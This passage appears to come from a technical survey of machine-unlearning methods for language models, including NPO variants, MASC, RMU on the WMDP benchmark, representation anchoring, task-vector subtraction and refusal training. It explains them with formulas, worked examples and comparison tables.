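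Another line of work tries to even out the forgetting across examples. Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, followed individual TOFU examples through an NPO run. Examples that began with similar losses soon separated, so that continuing until the hard ones were gone meant over-forgetting the easy ones. One version of their remedy trains only on the worse-forgotten half of each batch. The other keeps every example but gives it a weight proportional to

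$$e^{\ell_f/\tau},$$

where $\ell_f$ is its forget loss, high when the example is still poorly forgotten, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Added to NPO on TOFU, both versions improved forget quality by more than 20%.

### Stopping when the true token loses its lead

Margin self-correction, or MASC, the June 2026 method of Di Gennaro and colleagues, has a brake and a stopping rule based on the same quantity. At each position in a forget-set answer, it compares the logit of the true token with those of the $k$ most likely other tokens. In the simplest version, the margin is

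$$m = z_t - \log\sum_{v\in S_k} e^{z_v},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of those $k$ alternatives. This is the logarithm of the true token's probability divided by the combined probability of the alternatives.

In the earlier prediction for the location of Mira Holt's office, the model gave probabilities of 0.70 to "Houston", 0.20 to "Texas" and 0.08 to "Dallas". With $k = 2$, the margin is $\log(0.70/0.28)$, or 0.92. The operator chooses a limit $\rho$ on the true token's share of the total probability of these three tokens, which sets the margin's threshold at $\log(\rho/(1-\rho))$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the threshold is zero, and "Houston" must become no more likely than "Texas" and "Dallas" combined. Training lowers the margin until it is slightly below the threshold, where the loss becomes zero. A KL term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retain data.

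During training, the program checks 8 to 16 examples from the forget set and stops when the share of tokens above the threshold falls to a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. If an answer of $T$ tokens meets the condition at a fraction of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its positions, the chance of producing it exactly is at most

$$\rho^{\lceil(1-\varepsilon)T\rceil}.$$

This guarantee is much stronger for long texts than for short secrets. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limit is about one in a trillion for a fifty-token passage, but 6% for a five-token email address. The check also averages over a small sample, so it doesn't establish that any particular address meets the condition.

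MASC's clearest advantage is speed. Unlearning 10% of TOFU's authors took 88 seconds, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for the other methods. Some of the speedup may come from training only small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, MASC scored 65 for retained knowledge after 65 seconds, while NPO with a KL term scored 68 after 2,570 seconds. On MUSE's news articles, MASC was again far faster, but its score for retained knowledge fell from 55 to 23, compared with 44 for NPO with a KL term. However, NPO forgot much less of the news, scoring 52 on the forget set against 19 for MASC.

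### When the forget and retain gradients conflict

The comparison of gradients that Wang and colleagues used to measure the spillover from ascent works for any unlearning objective. Let $R(D)$ be the ordinary loss on some data $D$, and $L_u$ the unlearning objective. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers $L_u$ changes the loss on $D$ by approximately

$$\Delta R(D) \approx -\eta\,\nabla R(D)\cdot\nabla L_u.$$

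They call this dot product the gradient effect. A negative value means that the step raises the loss on $D$, which is the goal when $D$ is the forget set but is harmful when $D$ is any other data.

For gradient ascent, the objective's gradient is $-g_F$, where $g_F$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set. If $g_R$ is the same gradient for the retain set, an ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the retain loss by about $\eta\,g_F\cdot g_R$. The more similar the two gradients are, the more the retain loss rises. In TOFU, both sets consist of questions about invented authors in the same style, so we should expect the gradients to be considerably similar.

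In principle there is a way around the conflict. Wang and colleagues note that, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some step raises the forget loss without raising the retain loss. One such step removes from $g_F$ the part that lies along $g_R$:

$$g_F - \frac{g_F\cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\,g_R.$$

This protection slows forgetting. If the cosine of the angle between the forget and retain gradients is $c$, the step keeps only $1-c^2$ of its original effect on the forget set, which is 36% when $c$ is 0.8 and about 10% when $c$ is 0.95. The protection also holds only for small steps and only on average across the retain examples, so the model's recall of individual facts can still get worse.

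None of the objectives that Wang and colleagues tested produced such a path on its own. All of them harmed performance on other data overall, with the largest effects in the network's early layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge. NPO did less harm than gradient ascent but also produced less forgetting. Its multiplier tended to give more weight to examples whose removal did little damage, but those examples often contributed little to forgetting as well. The token-wise version did better, with a strong effect on the forget set and a small one on other data.

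Small harms still accumulate over many steps, so Wang and colleagues recommend a retain term with every objective. When they tested NPO, the KL term protected other data better than the ordinary loss on retain examples did. Their analysis is limited because it leaves out how the gradients change during a step and relies on the loss, which can be a poor measure of what a model knows.

### When the answer comes back as a paraphrase

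The brakes and retain terms control how far the model moves, but not where the lost probability goes. Under ascent, the most likely alternatives to the true answer gain probability first, and these are often paraphrases of it. Li and colleagues found that this problem lasts longer under NPO. Its brake stopped the model from collapsing, so the most likely alternatives stayed likely until the end of the run, whereas ascent eventually made them improbable too.

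Standard scores did not show that the model still gave correct information after unlearning. After NPO, its answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa still named English, but the answer's word overlap with the true answer fell from 1.00 before unlearning to 0.20. When asked for another book by Xin Lee Williams, an invented author, the model gave the correct title, "The Village That Vanished", in a reworded sentence.

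To see how common such answers were, Li and colleagues asked another language model to rate how close the answers were in meaning to the originals. NPO's answers were nearly as close as the original model's most likely paraphrases, and much closer than the retrained model's answers. But the rating instructions are contradictory, since they define the top score as both successful unlearning and identical meaning, so the probability curves and the examples are better evidence.

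Their remedy is to unlearn the model's own favourite answers as well. The token version, BS-T, replaces the single true token in the ascent loss with a mixture:

$$y = (1-\lambda)\,e(t) + \lambda\,s,$$

where $e(t)$ is 1 at the true token and 0 elsewhere, and $s$ is the model's current distribution over its $k$ most likely tokens, treated as fixed during the step. The change in the logits becomes $\eta(p-y)$ instead of $\eta(p-e(t))$.

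For an eight-billion-weight model, Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $k$ to 10. In the four-token example, this $\lambda$ reduces the upward push on "Texas" only from 0.20 to 0.16. If the $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, $s$ is nearly equal to $p$, and the whole update is gradient ascent at four-fifths strength. BS-T can therefore hardly redirect the probability in the early steps for well-memorized answers. Its benefits probably arise later, when the distribution has spread out.

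The sequence version, BS-S, addresses the paraphrases more directly. It samples several complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Li and colleagues used four samples per question, and more than five exceeded the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. They combined forgetting and utility into one score. When the task was to make an eight-billion-parameter model forget 10% of the authors, BS-S scored 0.64 and NPO 0.63, compared with 0.65 for the retrained model. When the task was to forget 5%, BS-S scored 0.60 and NPO 0.53.

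Under both versions, the most likely paraphrases became steadily less probable. The examples also show reduced fluency. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-S model no longer mentioned English but produced a partly unintelligible sentence.

### Where the methods stood in 2025 and 2026

Three recent comparisons tested these methods on forgetting 10% of the authors in the TOFU benchmark. They used different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Wang and colleagues measured extraction strength, which reflects how little of an answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest. Li and colleagues combined four measures of forgetting, including the probability of paraphrased answers. The table's figures from Di Gennaro and colleagues are average probabilities of the true answer. Li and colleagues used a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights,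 and the other two comparisons used Llama-2 models with seven billion.

| Method | Wang and colleagues: extraction, forget set (lower is better) | Extraction, retain set (higher is better) | Li and colleagues: forgetting (higher is better) | Utility | Di Gennaro and colleagues: probability of true answer (lower is better) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
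| Retrained model | – | – | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Gradient difference | – | – | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | – | – | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Weighted ascent | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.70 | – | – |
| BS-S | – | – | 0.58 | 0.71 | – | – |
| MASC | – | – | – | – | 0.33 | 0.67 |

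All the methods in the first comparison had a KL term, but gradient ascent still collapsed. NPO also had one in the third comparison.

NPO and weighted ascent rank in opposite order in the first two comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that weighted ascent removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved far more of the rest, and they recommend it as the default partly because it has only one setting to tune. Li and colleagues found NPO clearly better at forgetting, with equal utility. The results probably differ partly because the studies used different measures. On TOFU's own forget quality measure, NPO also beat weighted ascent in Wang and colleagues' tests, though neither came close to the 0.05 threshold. In Li and colleagues' comparison, NPO's forgetting score equals the retrained model's, even though the same study showed that NPO left facts in place as paraphrases.

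Tuning matters at least as much. Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested NPO on Llama-2 models of the same size, with 5% of the authors to forget. Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.79, while Wang and colleagues' result corresponds to about 0.00005. The two groups used different retain terms, and Wang and colleagues trained for only five passes over the data. SimNPO, weighted ascent, BS-S and MASC each had the best overall results in the paper that introduced them, so an advantage of a few hundredths over a baseline is weak evidence for choosing one method over another.

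## Methods that change hidden states or edit weights directly

Gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods directly lower the probability of the true answer. The training-pipeline family also includes representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts the model's intermediate computations on forget-set text, and task arithmetic, which subtracts a set of learned changes from the weights.

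### Steering hidden states towards a random vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, and the model turns the final hidden state into logits. A fact can already be present in the hidden state well before the final layer. *TULIP* (2026) tested this with a retrained model that predicted only 61% of the forget set's target tokens correctly. Replacing one of its hidden states with the original model's, at the position where the model predicts the next token, raised accuracy to 100%, so the later layers only had to turn information already in that hidden state into a prediction.

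RMU tries to keep the answer from reaching that point. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *The WMDP Benchmark*. In the form that Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) analyse in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the loss has two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\lVert h_w(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_R}\lVert h_w(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

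Here $h_w(x)$ is the hidden state at one layer of the model being revised, and $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the original model's hidden state at the same layer. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector drawn once before training, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The first term pulls all hidden states on forget text towards the same random target. The second keeps hidden states on retain text close to their original values.

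The forget term can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the hidden state approaches $cu$, so RMU doesn't have the runaway updates of gradient ascent. RMU also changes few weights. In their main comparison, Dang and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, and updated only layers 5, 6 and 7. They trained for 500 steps with $c = 6.5$ and $\lambda = 1200$.

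### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Unlike a privacy benchmark, WMDP tests whether a method can remove a whole area of knowledge given only samples of it. The forget set therefore consists of biology papers and passages from GitHub, and the method never trains on the test questions. The method has no retrained model to imitate, and success means lowering accuracy to 25%, the score for guessing, while preserving other abilities.

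On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 28.8% in biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% in cybersecurity. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

Li, Pan and colleagues also describe a version called CUT, which replaces RMU's random direction with a more specific one. They subtract the hidden state for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from the one for "You are a novice at" it, and push the hidden states of forget text along the difference. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as two names for one method, but their targets are different. CUT's overall results on Zephyr-7B were similar to RMU's. Its college biology score hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but its score on introductory virology, most of which is harmless, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

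A model that malfunctions on every biology question would also score near 25%, so a score that low doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to pick the right answer from CUT's hidden states, and these did only slightly better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. Some of the recovery may have been new learning from that text, but they concluded that CUT doesn't protect models whose weights are public.

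### Why the output can be garbled or invented

Suppose RMU has worked perfectly, so that every token of a forget-set prompt has a hidden state of $cu$ plus a small error $\varepsilon$. Let $g$ stand for the remaining layers, $J$ for their derivative at $cu$, and $W$ for the matrix that produces the logits. Then

$$\text{logits} \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon.$$

The first part is the same for every forget-set prompt, so only the small error can distinguish one question from another. The hidden state therefore carries little information about the question or the words the model has just written, and the model can't continue a sentence sensibly. One CUT model produced "It are an, and are part of the" when an attacker tried to extract an answer. If a prompt only partly resembles the forget set, its hidden state probably moves only part of the way, which could leave enough information for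 a fluent sentence but not for the right fact.

Dang and colleagues interpret these outputs as a loss of confidence. They recorded the largest logit for each of 30 generated tokens on 3,260 WMDP questions and found that RMU shifted these values downwards. This is indirect evidence, because a token with a low logit can still have a high probability if the other logits are even lower.

The same calculation explains why RMU resists some attacks. An attacker searching for a prompt that extracts the answer usually follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's tokens. If the hidden state hardly depends on those tokens, the gradient is close to zero. In a test with one biology and one cybersecurity prompt, such a search extracted answers from an ordinary 34-billion-weight model within 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the CUT version after 2,500 steps. An attacker who can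 fine-tune the model doesn't face this obstacle, because they can change the weights.

### Other targets for the hidden state

RMU depends heavily on the choice of layer. With $c$ fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that it worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31, where hidden states were already longer than 6.5 and their length did not change during training. This is probably because a few layers can easily add a large constant vector that outweighs a short hidden state, but to shrink a long one they must cancel different contents for every token.

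Adaptive RMU scales the target to a multiple of each hidden state's original length. At layer 7, it reduced biology accuracy to 23.7% and cybersecurity accuracy to 26.5%, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0%. Its advantage over RMU was larger at layers 11 to 31, where its biology accuracy was 15.6 points lower on average.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds a random vector to the old hidden state instead of replacing it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs the hidden state without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, and targets those features instead. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe another variant that steers the hidden states of forget text towards those of prompts that the model already refuses.

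Chen and colleagues propose a more meaningful target, the hidden state of a base model that was never trained on the private data. They call this representation anchoring.

| Method | Target for the hidden state on forget text | Does the target depend on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| CUT | $h_{\text{orig}}(x) + c\,(h_{\text{novice}} - h_{\text{expert}})$ | Yes, as a shifted copy of the old state |
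| RMU | $c\,u$ | No |
| Adaptive RMU | $b\,\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert\,u$ | Only in its length |
| Random steering vector | $h_{\text{orig}}(x) + c\,\epsilon$ | Yes, with noise added |
| Representation anchoring | $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ | Yes, as the base model processes it |

### Representation anchoring

Anchoring applies to every layer from a starting layer $l_0$ to the last:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{l=l_0}^{l_{\text{out}}} \gamma_l\,\lVert h_w^{(l)}(x) - h_{\text{base}}^{(l)}(x)\rVert^2,$$

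where $\gamma_l$ is the weight given to layer $l$. The full loss adds a retain term. For a question about Mira Holt's address, the model should end up computing roughly what the base model would, which might be a guess at an address but shouldn't be noise.

Chen and colleagues tried three starting layers on their 28-layer, Enron-trained Llama model. Their main test was fine-tuning recovery, the share of private details that the model outputs again after brief further training. They measured it separately for the part of the forget set used in unlearning and the part withheld from the operator.

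| Model | Recovery, part used in unlearning | Recovery, withheld part | Question answering on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6% (whole set) | – | 27.4 |
| Retrained model | 13.1% (whole set) | – | 26.7 |
| RMU | 18.3% | 20.3% | 8.4 |
| Anchoring from layer 16 | 47.8% | 47.8% | – |
| **Anchoring from layer 20** | 34.1% | 30.4% | 27.7 |
| Anchoring from layer 24 | 49.1% | 48.2% | – |

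Starting at layer 20 roughly halved recovery with no loss in question answering. RMU allowed less recovery but ruined the model's answers about news articles. The model's MMLU score fell by only about two points, so a multiple-choice test can evidently miss this kind of damage.

According to Chen and colleagues, starting at layer 24 leaves private information in the earlier layers. The result for layer 16 is harder to explain, because that version constrains the same layers as the layer-20 version plus four more. They observed that its hidden states moved away from the original model's at first and drifted back in later layers, but this doesn't explain why it failed. They tested only three starting points, so layer 20 is best treated as a setting that worked for this model.

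The comparison may also be unfair to RMU. Chen and colleagues computed RMU's loss at layer 20 and list layers 20 to 27 as updated. A loss at layer 20 has no gradient for later layers, so it could have changed only layer 20. Dang and colleagues instead spread the change over three early layers.

Anchoring's main limitation is that it needs a base model that never saw the forget set. Chen and colleagues had one because the emails entered their model only through fine-tuning. With such a base model, an operator could also fine-tune on the retain set alone and get the retrained model, so anchoring's advantage is that it saves compute. For facts learned in the original training, there is usually no such base model, and making one would mean retraining from scratch.

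### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task and define the resulting change in its weights as a task vector. Adding the vector to the starting model gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task. To unlearn a forget set, an operator takes four steps:

1. Copy the original model and train the copy on the forget set, with true answers and the ordinary loss, until it has overlearned them. Chen and colleagues used ten passes over the data.
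2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights to get the task vector, $\tau = w_{\text{over}} - w_{\text{orig}}$.
3. Subtract a multiple of it from the original model, $w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{orig}} - \alpha\tau$.
4. Test several values of $\alpha$ on held-out data and keep the best.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $w = (1, 2)$, and represents each prompt by two numbers. The score $s$ for the right answer is the dot product of the weights and those numbers, and the probability of that answer is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The prompt about Mira Holt's office is $(1, 0.5)$ and a prompt from the retain set is $(0, 1)$. Both score 2, so the model gives each right answer a probability of 0.88.

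Training on Mira's prompt moves the weights in the direction $(1, 0.5)$. If overtraining takes them to $(3, 3)$, the model assigns her office a probability of 0.99, and the task vector is $(2, 1)$.

| $\alpha$ | New weights | Probability, Mira's office | Probability, retain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | (0, 1.5) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (−3, 0) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

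The retain answer drops because both prompts use the second weight. The tradeoff also gets worse as $\alpha$ grows. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the retain answer by about 0.06 and Mira's office by 0.20, while raising it from 1 to 2 lowers them by 0.23 and 0.33.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar pattern when it transferred task vectors between image models. At $\alpha = 0.5$, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23 points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At $\alpha = 1$, the drops were 35.2 points on the target task and 4.5 and 6.7 points on the control tasks. Above $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell in parallel.

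Ilharco and colleagues mostly removed broad skills and behaviours. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector, which cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent eliminated the toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither the rate of toxic outputs nor perplexity, so the direction of the task vector matters.

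Individual facts are harder to isolate. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined the 30 largest entries of a negated task vector for TOFU's invented authors. Most of them would move the weights in a direction that also raised the retain loss. Their remedy multiplies each entry by

$$\frac{|g_F|}{|g_F| + |g_R|},$$

where $g_F$ and $g_R$ are that weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets. A weight whose forget gradient is three times its retain gradient keeps 75% of its change, or 90% in a version that squares the gradients. They also start the overtraining from the base model instead of the original one, to get a purer record of the forget set, so their version has the same requirement as anchoring.

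In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) avoid overtraining by calculating which part of the total weight change from training acts on the forget set's hidden states but not on the retain set's. They tested the method mostly on image classifiers, with only a preliminary study on a language model. They warn that it can't remove randomly scattered individual examples, because the hidden states of such examples have no distinct directions. Private records spread across many people may well be of this kind.

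### What the grouping hides

Chen and colleagues put RMU and task vectors in the same family as gradient ascent because all of them change the loss or the weights and use the true forget-set text. For task vectors the kinship is close. If the overtraining consists of plain gradient steps of size $\eta$, passing through weights $w_0, w_1, \dots$, then

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\eta\sum_k \nabla L(D_F, w_k).$$

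Subtracting a task vector is equivalent to gradient ascent, except that the gradients come from a model that is learning the answers better instead of forgetting them. Those gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain of the answers, so the task vector stops growing, whereas gradient ascent keeps changing the weights.

RMU has more in common with relabelling. It replaces the correct hidden state with a false one and trains the model to match it, much as relabelling replaces the correct answer, and in both cases training settles once the model matches the target. Ren and colleagues group the methods the same way. They separate methods intended to remove knowledge, such as task arithmetic and gradient ascent, from those intended only to suppress it, such as RMU, refusals and false answers. They add that methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it, so their grouping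 describes aims better than results.

Qiu and colleagues separate two choices that RMU combines, the loss and the set of weights to update. An operator could apply gradient ascent to three early layers, or RMU's loss to the whole network below the chosen layer. A difference between RMU and gradient ascent may therefore come from either choice. An average over the whole family would hide the effects of both, especially as RMU and task vectors performed very differently in Chen and colleagues' tests on personal data.

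## Replacing answers with refusals or random answers

The simplest substitute labels in data manipulation are random answers, other people's real answers and refusals such as "I don't know".

### Building the relabelled sets

Suppose the forget set holds the email addresses of three invented people. An operator could relabel it in any of these ways:

| Person in the prompt | True answer | Random labelling | Random mapping | Refusal |
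|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Holt | mira.holt@example.org | info@example.com | paul.reyes@example.org | I do not know the answer |
| Paul Reyes | paul.reyes@example.org | studio@example.net | anna.lind@example.org | I'm not sure |
| Anna Lind | anna.lind@example.org | desk4@example.com | mira.holt@example.org | That's a mystery to me |

Chen and colleagues define random labelling as replacing answers with random but sensible-looking outputs, and random mapping as shuffling the existing answers among the prompts. On average, a random shuffle leaves one prompt with its original answer, however large the forget set is, so the operator has to check for matches.

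The loss is the same for all three. For a prompt $q$ and substitute label $a'$, it is

$$\ell = -\log p_w(a' \mid q) = -\sum_i \log p_w(a'_i \mid q, a'_{<i}).$$

The appendix of *PrivUn* prints this formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimizing that version would make the substitute less likely. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the refusal loss with the correct sign.

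The refusal baseline comes from Maini and colleagues, who pair each forget-set question with one of their 100 refusals and add the ordinary loss on retain examples:

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(D_R, w) + L(D_F^{\text{idk}}, w).$$

They call this method preference optimization, although its loss doesn't compare a preferred answer with a rejected one. Chen and colleagues attribute random labelling to the same benchmark, but none of the benchmark's four baselines uses random answers.

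In the original TOFU tests, refusal training at first sharply reduced utility and raised forget quality, but both changes then partly reversed. Like the other three baselines, it never reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the task was to forget 1% of the authors, even after ten passes over the data. This is unsurprising because forget quality compares true answers with wrong ones, and training on a refusal does little to change which are more probable.

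### Why shuffled answers can leak

Random mapping replaces the address in Mira Holt's training example, but uses it as the answer to Anna Lind's prompt. The model therefore still learns to produce every private string in the forget set. Since the prompts differ only in the name, some of what it learns on Anna's prompt carries over to Mira's.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Treat each address as a single token, let only the last layer change, and suppose that 80% of each prompt's update carries over to the other two. Before unlearning, the model gives each person's own address a probability of 10% and the other two addresses 1% each, and it spreads the rest thinly over many other answers. One combined step of size 1 on the shuffled labels changes the logit of Mira's address, on her own prompt, by

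$$\underbrace{-0.10}_{\text{Mira's prompt}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.8\,(1-0.01)}_{\text{Anna's prompt}} \;-\; \underbrace{0.8\,(0.01)}_{\text{Paul's prompt}} \;\approx\; +0.68.$$

The probability of her true address rises from 10% to about 18%, even though her prompt is labeled with Paul's address, which reaches only 2%. Further training would eventually fit the shuffled pairs and lower the probability of the true address, but a short run could stop before then. If that probability had started at 90%, the same step would have lowered it by only about one percentage point.

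Shuffling is therefore most likely to backfire on details the model has only partly memorized. Chen and colleagues' original model had many of these, since it revealed about 15% of the private details when asked directly and 61% after brief fine-tuning. Models trained on shuffled labels leaked more than the original. Chen and colleagues suggest only that new labels can reinforce memorized patterns. The carry-over between prompts is a plausible mechanism, but they did not test it. It can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on refusals, which contain no private strings, also leaked slightly more than the original. Some of the increase may come from training on the question-and-answer format itself.

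### Randomness at every token

Random labelling avoids recirculating private strings, but the operator still has to find suitable false answers. Yuan and colleagues dispense with labels altogether and train the model towards a uniform distribution over its vocabulary. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $K$, they minimize

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U) = \log K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t),$$

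where $P_t$ is the model's prediction at position $t$, $U$ is the uniform distribution and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The loss is lowest when every token is equally likely, and the model can settle there without the fluctuations that random labels cause.

Combined with an ordinary retain term, this maximum-entropy method had the best balance of forgetting and utility in Yuan and colleagues' TOFU tests. The trained model answered forget-set questions with strings of unrelated characters. When asked about the occupations of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, it still gave the full true answer after one pass over the data, but produced gibberish after two. The model that produced gibberish had a forget quality of 0.29, above the 0.05 threshold.

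### The case for a refusal

A refusal is at least readable. When Yuan and colleagues asked for book titles by Takashi Nakamura, another invented author, a model unlearned by gradient difference repeated "Nak", one unlearned with NPO named a real title, and the refusal-trained model answered "I'm not well-versed in that subject."

A refusal also avoids giving people false information, whereas even the retrained model makes things up. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o check a retrained model's answers about authors the model had never seen, and GPT-4o judged 74% of the answers to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. A method that imitated the retrained model perfectly would invent facts at the same rate. Yuan and colleagues point out that other people may believe and spread these inventions, which could force the person they describe to reveal the truth to correct them. For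 example, Mira Holt might have to publish her real address to stop people using a false one.

However, if a model guesses at everyone else's address and declines only for Mira, its refusal suggests that someone had her data removed. A refusal is therefore better than a guess only if the operator is more concerned about false information than about revealing the deletion request.

### Over-refusal and answer preservation

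Refusal training often spreads to questions the model should still answer. Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to refuse questions about 5% of the invented authors in TOFU. To protect its other answers, they also trained it on the retain data with the ordinary loss, but it still refused nearly all questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general knowledge.

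On retained questions, the model still assigned each true token an average probability of 0.74, given the true tokens before it, but the word overlap between its own answers and the true ones was 0.01. A refusal has to be more probable than the true answer only at the start, because after "I'm not" the rest follows easily. A model can therefore refuse a question while still assigning high probability to nearly every word of the right answer.

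The retain term raises the probability of the true answer but doesn't specifically penalize the refusal. It also misses roughly three-quarters of the retained questions under TOFU's procedure, which draws one retain example for each forget example. Five passes over 200 forget-set questions use about 1,000 draws from 3,800 retained questions.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is answer preservation, a retain term that makes the refusal compete directly with the true answer. For a retained question $q$ with true answer $a$ and a randomly chosen refusal $a'$, the loss is

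$$\ell_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_w(a'\mid q)}{p_w(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{AP}} = W\,\big(\nabla\log p_w(a'\mid q)-\nabla\log p_w(a\mid q)\big), \qquad W=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p_w(a\mid q)}{p_w(a'\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}}.$$

Each step makes the refusal less likely and the true answer more likely. The multiplier $W$ grows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the true answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, $W$ is 0.09 when the true answer is ten billion times as likely as the refusal, 0.5 when they are equally likely, and 0.8 when the refusal is a million times as likely as the true answer. Ratios this large are normal for whole sentences, since eight tokens with a probability of 5% each have a joint probability of about one in 25 billion.

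The table compares refusal training with the two kinds of protection. Utility is a harmonic mean, so a single score near zero brings it close to zero. The forgetting score is higher when the model's answers to forget-set questions are less similar to the true answers.

| Authors to forget | Protection | Utility | Forgetting | Word overlap on retained questions | Probability of true tokens on retained questions |
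|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ordinary loss | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 1% | Answer preservation | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 5% | Ordinary loss | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 5% | Answer preservation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 10% | Ordinary loss | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Answer preservation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Answer preservation largely solved over-refusal on TOFU with little reduction in forgetting. When asked who the well-known romance writer from Kingston, Jamaica was, a question about a retained author, the model trained with the ordinary retain loss replied "That's a mystery to me as well," while the one trained with answer preservation correctly named Jordan Sinclair. However, the true answers to the forget-set questions also remained in the model, with an average token probability of about 0.7 in all three cases.

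The method did less well with facts from a model's original training. Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights to refuse questions about 20 real people, then tested it on other people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Utility on those other people fell from 0.61 to zero with the ordinary retain loss and to 0.53 with answer preservation. On TriviaQA, a general quiz, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.25 with the ordinary retain loss and to 0.34 with answer preservation. When they trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, the TriviaQA score with answer preservation was 0.47.

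Repeated unlearning requests can also weaken the protection. When Yuan and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's authors nine times in a row, answer preservation kept answers about the remaining authors intact, but utility fell almost to zero by the end because the model lost general knowledge. Adding unrelated instructions to the shrinking retain set largely prevented this.

### Refusals tied to one question format

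Refusal training can fail when someone rewords a question, even though over-refusal might suggest that the model has learned to refuse too broadly. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to refuse direct questions about 200 famous people. They then asked for facts about these people in four formats, including one where the model had to spell out the answer character by character. The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell relative to the original Llama 3 model with eight billion weights.

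| Format | Refusal training: forget set | Refusal training: retain set | Gradient ascent: forget set | Gradient ascent: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58% | 48% | 42% | 8% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 29% | 49% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Spelled out | 19% | 14% | 15% | 4% |

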